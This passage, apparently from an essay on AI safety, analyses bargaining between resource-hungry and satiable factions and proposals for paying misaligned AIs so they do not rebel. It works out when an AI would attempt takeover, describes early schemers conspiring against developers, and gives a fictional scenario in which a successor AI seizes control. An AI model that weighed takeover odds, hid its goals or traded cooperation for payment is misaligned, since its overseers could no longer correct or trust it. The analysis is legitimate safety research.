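units, and it already has 95. If the war would destroy only one unit, attacking pays once p is above 96%. If it would destroy 5 units or more, attacking never pays, even if victory is certain. So the modest faction is safe from a maximiser that only wants its resources if it can reliably destroy them before losing them. This doesn't help against a maximiser that sees those 5 units as a danger, for instance because they could be enough to build a terrible weapon.

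The modest faction could instead keep all 40 units and hand over only the surplus they produce beyond its needs. It would still have its 40 units if the maximiser broke the deal. But the maximiser would reinvest the surplus, so the balance of power would keep shifting, though more slowly.

A satiable faction can therefore lose almost all of its share of resources and still have everything it wants, if its remaining holdings are secure.

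### What abundance changes

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that fast growth makes bargains like this easier. When resources are fixed, one party can gain only at another's expense. But if AI could multiply all resources a thousandfold, getting a fair share of the increase would matter much more than getting the largest share.

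Suppose two factions each hold half of everything, and growth is about to multiply the total. They can share the result equally, or one of them can try to seize 90%. If the attempt fails, that faction keeps what it has now but gets none of the growth. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Total resources multiply by | Each doubling has the same value (η = 1) | Value is proportional to resources (η = 0) |
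|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 56% |

For the faction with an η of 1, abundance makes seizure a bad bet unless success is nearly certain. The paperclip maximiser also becomes more cautious at first, but the chance of success it requires soon stops rising, because 90% of a huge total is always 1.8 times as good to it as 50%. Drexler uses an η of 1 in his illustration and adds that some desires are satiable, which strengthens his case. His argument is therefore reassuring about factions with satiable or strongly curved goals, but much less reassuring about the factions that the selection argument warns of.

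Drexler sees difficulties with people too. He thinks great wealth would only partly soften the desire for higher status than others, and that the desire for power over others would remain a problem. He also claims that stable defence is possible between parties with very unequal resources, but says a full treatment is beyond the article's scope. Unless that claim holds, abundance doesn't solve the modest faction's problem, because a rival a thousand times richer can build a thousand times as many weapons.

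### Limits on growth

If factions can't trust a fast-growing rival to keep its promises later, they could try to agree on a limit to everyone's growth. Such an agreement would need frequent inspections. Suppose a faction freezes its visible growth but hides 1% of its resources and lets them double every year. The hidden part will be as large as the visible part in less than seven years, or less than seven months if resources can double every month.

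Paperclip maximisers might accept a bargain, because a war or an arms race would leave them with fewer paperclips. Bargaining is harder with locust-like factions, which want growth for its own sake. Rivals can normally persuade a party to hold back now by giving it resources it can use later, but a locust faction has no later use for resources and values them only as growth. If it would otherwise grow by 100 units, rivals would have to give it at least 100 units to stand still, so it would grow by that much anyway. Carlsmith compares cooperating with locusts to cooperating with a program that always cheats.

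Locusts could still respond to threats. A locust faction that expects to lose a war should prefer slow growth to none, so it might obey a limit on its growth while its rivals were able and willing to crush it. The rivals would have to stay that strong forever to keep the limit in place.

For this reason, Carlsmith considers preventing the contest. Somebody could forbid creating agents with locust-like goals, or limit space settlement, reproduction, technology and weapons. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A power that could enforce such limits might become totalitarian. It might also just be incompetent and hold back learning and experiment, as guilds and monopolies do.

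Enforcement might not even work, because the enforcers could fall out or their own goals could drift. Carlsmith also points out that selection happens at many levels at once, and it is unclear whether anyone could stop it at every level.

Any party that can impose limits on every faction already has hegemony, or nearly has it. Preventing the hungriest faction from taking control may therefore mean giving control to someone else first, though a coalition that no single member dominated would be less dangerous than one ruler.

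*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on what matters most for the long-term future, offers a way to weigh the downsides of containment. Its example is a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1% risk of human extinction but make the future 5% less valuable through greater conformity and authoritarian control. That would be worse than accepting the risk, because it would leave 95% of the future's value, compared with an average of 99% without the government.

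The same calculation gives a different answer if the danger is larger. If unrestrained locusts would destroy 20% of the future's value on average, as the commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed, limits that prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile even if they made the future 15% worse. Limits that prevented only half the loss would be worthwhile only if they made the future no more than 11% worse. Nobody can estimate these figures with any confidence.

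A defensive advantage protects small factions from large ones, but also protects factions that break treaties. Another commenter on the talk points out that if defence always won, nobody could fight a just war to end even a terrible regime around another star. Any limits would therefore have to be in place before factions spread out, when people know least about which limits they will need.

Carlsmith tentatively thinks the best futures probably require considerable restraint on locust-like competition, despite the risks. He concedes in the discussion that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he was free to choose the goal that would make them hardest to bargain with. If few factions have such goals, a narrow ban might be enough.

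### Which misaligned AIs could humans buy off?

People might one day share the world with several AI factions whose goals nobody intended. To prepare, some researchers propose building AI systems that would settle for a modest payment, or making deals with systems that are still too weak to take over. Nobody has yet tried either approach with an AI that could threaten human control.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. It recommends a particular curve,

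u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly the value flattens. This curve has a ceiling of 1, so a goal that follows it is satiable.

With α at 0.01, an AI that has $100 gets 63% of its maximum possible utility. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the whole universe and humans have a 51% chance of paying what they promise. An offer of about $394 would then make it prefer to cooperate. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about ten cents a day.

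An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted the humans completely. If it thought they had only a 51% chance of keeping their side of the deal, it would demand 98%.

More generally, if the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and that humans would pay with probability q, the lowest acceptable offer is

−ln(1 − p/q)/α.

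When q is 90% and p is 50%, the price is only about $81. As p approaches q, the price rises without limit, and once p reaches q, no offer is large enough. An AI that is sure it can win will therefore rebel however little it wants. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this and suggests making deals with less powerful AIs and using their help to align later, stronger ones.

The proposal leaves a lot of room for error in α. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the price would still be only about $3.9 million, which could be reasonable for an AI capable of taking over the world. If α were too large, the AI might prefer stealing a few dollars for certain to earning more with some risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* also suggests paying every running copy separately, in case the copies don't care about one another. Paying a million copies ten cents a day each would cost $36.5 million a year.

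Mixed goals are a more serious worry. The faction described earlier gets one point for each of its first 10 units of resources and a thousandth of a point for every unit it holds. If humans give it 10 units and a takeover would bring it 1,000, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 91%. If a takeover would bring it a million units, a 1% chance is enough. Even a faint insatiable desire can outweigh a generous offer when a takeover would bring enough resources, so developers would have to make the AI's preferences level off for amounts as large as the universe's resources, as well as for the amounts humans might offer.

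Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* accepts that powerful AIs whose goals depend on how much they control would ignore an offer and try to take over. It focuses on earlier AIs, which are misaligned enough to conspire against their developers but too weak to have much chance of winning. In its fictional scenario, one such AI never tries to take over, and nobody discovers its true goals. Its more capable successor, deployed in December 2028, eventually takes over. If humans had paid the first AI to reveal its goals, they might never have deployed the second.

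An early AI would find a deal less attractive if it expected its successors to share its goals, because it could leave the takeover to them. *Making deals with early schemers* practically rules out shared goals if the AI cares only about itself. A commenter on the proposal says that satisfying schemers whose desires level off at the largest scales would take a very small fraction of future resources.

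Developers could also give an AI what it wants without negotiating. Redwood Research suggests that they consider satisfying preferences that require few resources, unless they catch the AI behaving dangerously, or doing so would make it less useful or carry a substantial risk of making its goals more ambitious. The main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but cares so much about scoring well that its safety research is sloppy. If it received a high score regardless of its work, it might do the research properly. Redwood Research still regards avoiding unintended goals as the first line of defence.

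*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* asks whether developers should deliberately give AIs a preference that takes few resources to satisfy. In its example, an AI wants a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk and discounts the future at 21% a year, so half of all the value comes from the first three years. The discounting would limit the AI's incentive to seize the planet to guard its cube forever, since everything after the first 50 years would be worth about a hundred-thousandth of the total. One objection is that AIs will crave reward anyway, and adding a second craving might not weaken the first.

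All these schemes depend on trust, and AIs have little reason to trust people. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans control a great deal of what an AI sees, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* aims to let companies make offers an AI could believe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon, without long-term promises. None of this requires the AI to be conscious. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told the news site Transformer that it only has to respond to incentives.

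If there are several misaligned factions, humans will have to compete for a modest AI's help. A paperclip maximiser could offer it far more than people can afford in return for help with a takeover. But an AI that is content with 5 units chooses the bidder most likely to leave it with 5 units, even if another offers more. If the AI from the first example thinks humans have a 90% chance of paying and the maximiser has an 80% chance of delivering a fortune, humans need to offer only about $220 to win it over. People who had kept their promises for years could therefore win its help over a much richer rival.

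This works less well with AIs that have what Keynes called relative needs. If ten AIs each wanted to be the richest, humans could satisfy only one of them.

An AI's appetite determines how much others must offer it for a deal more than whether it will keep the deal. A satiable AI has little to gain by cheating while it feels safe, but it may cheat if it thinks it will soon stop receiving what it was promised. A paperclip maximiser will keep a deal for as long as breaking it looks like a worse gamble than keeping it, so people would have to stay strong enough to keep those odds in their favour. An AI with a firm rule against breaking promises might be reliable however much it wanted, but its successors might not have the same rule. People would therefore need to know what kind of successor it planned to build before letting it build one.
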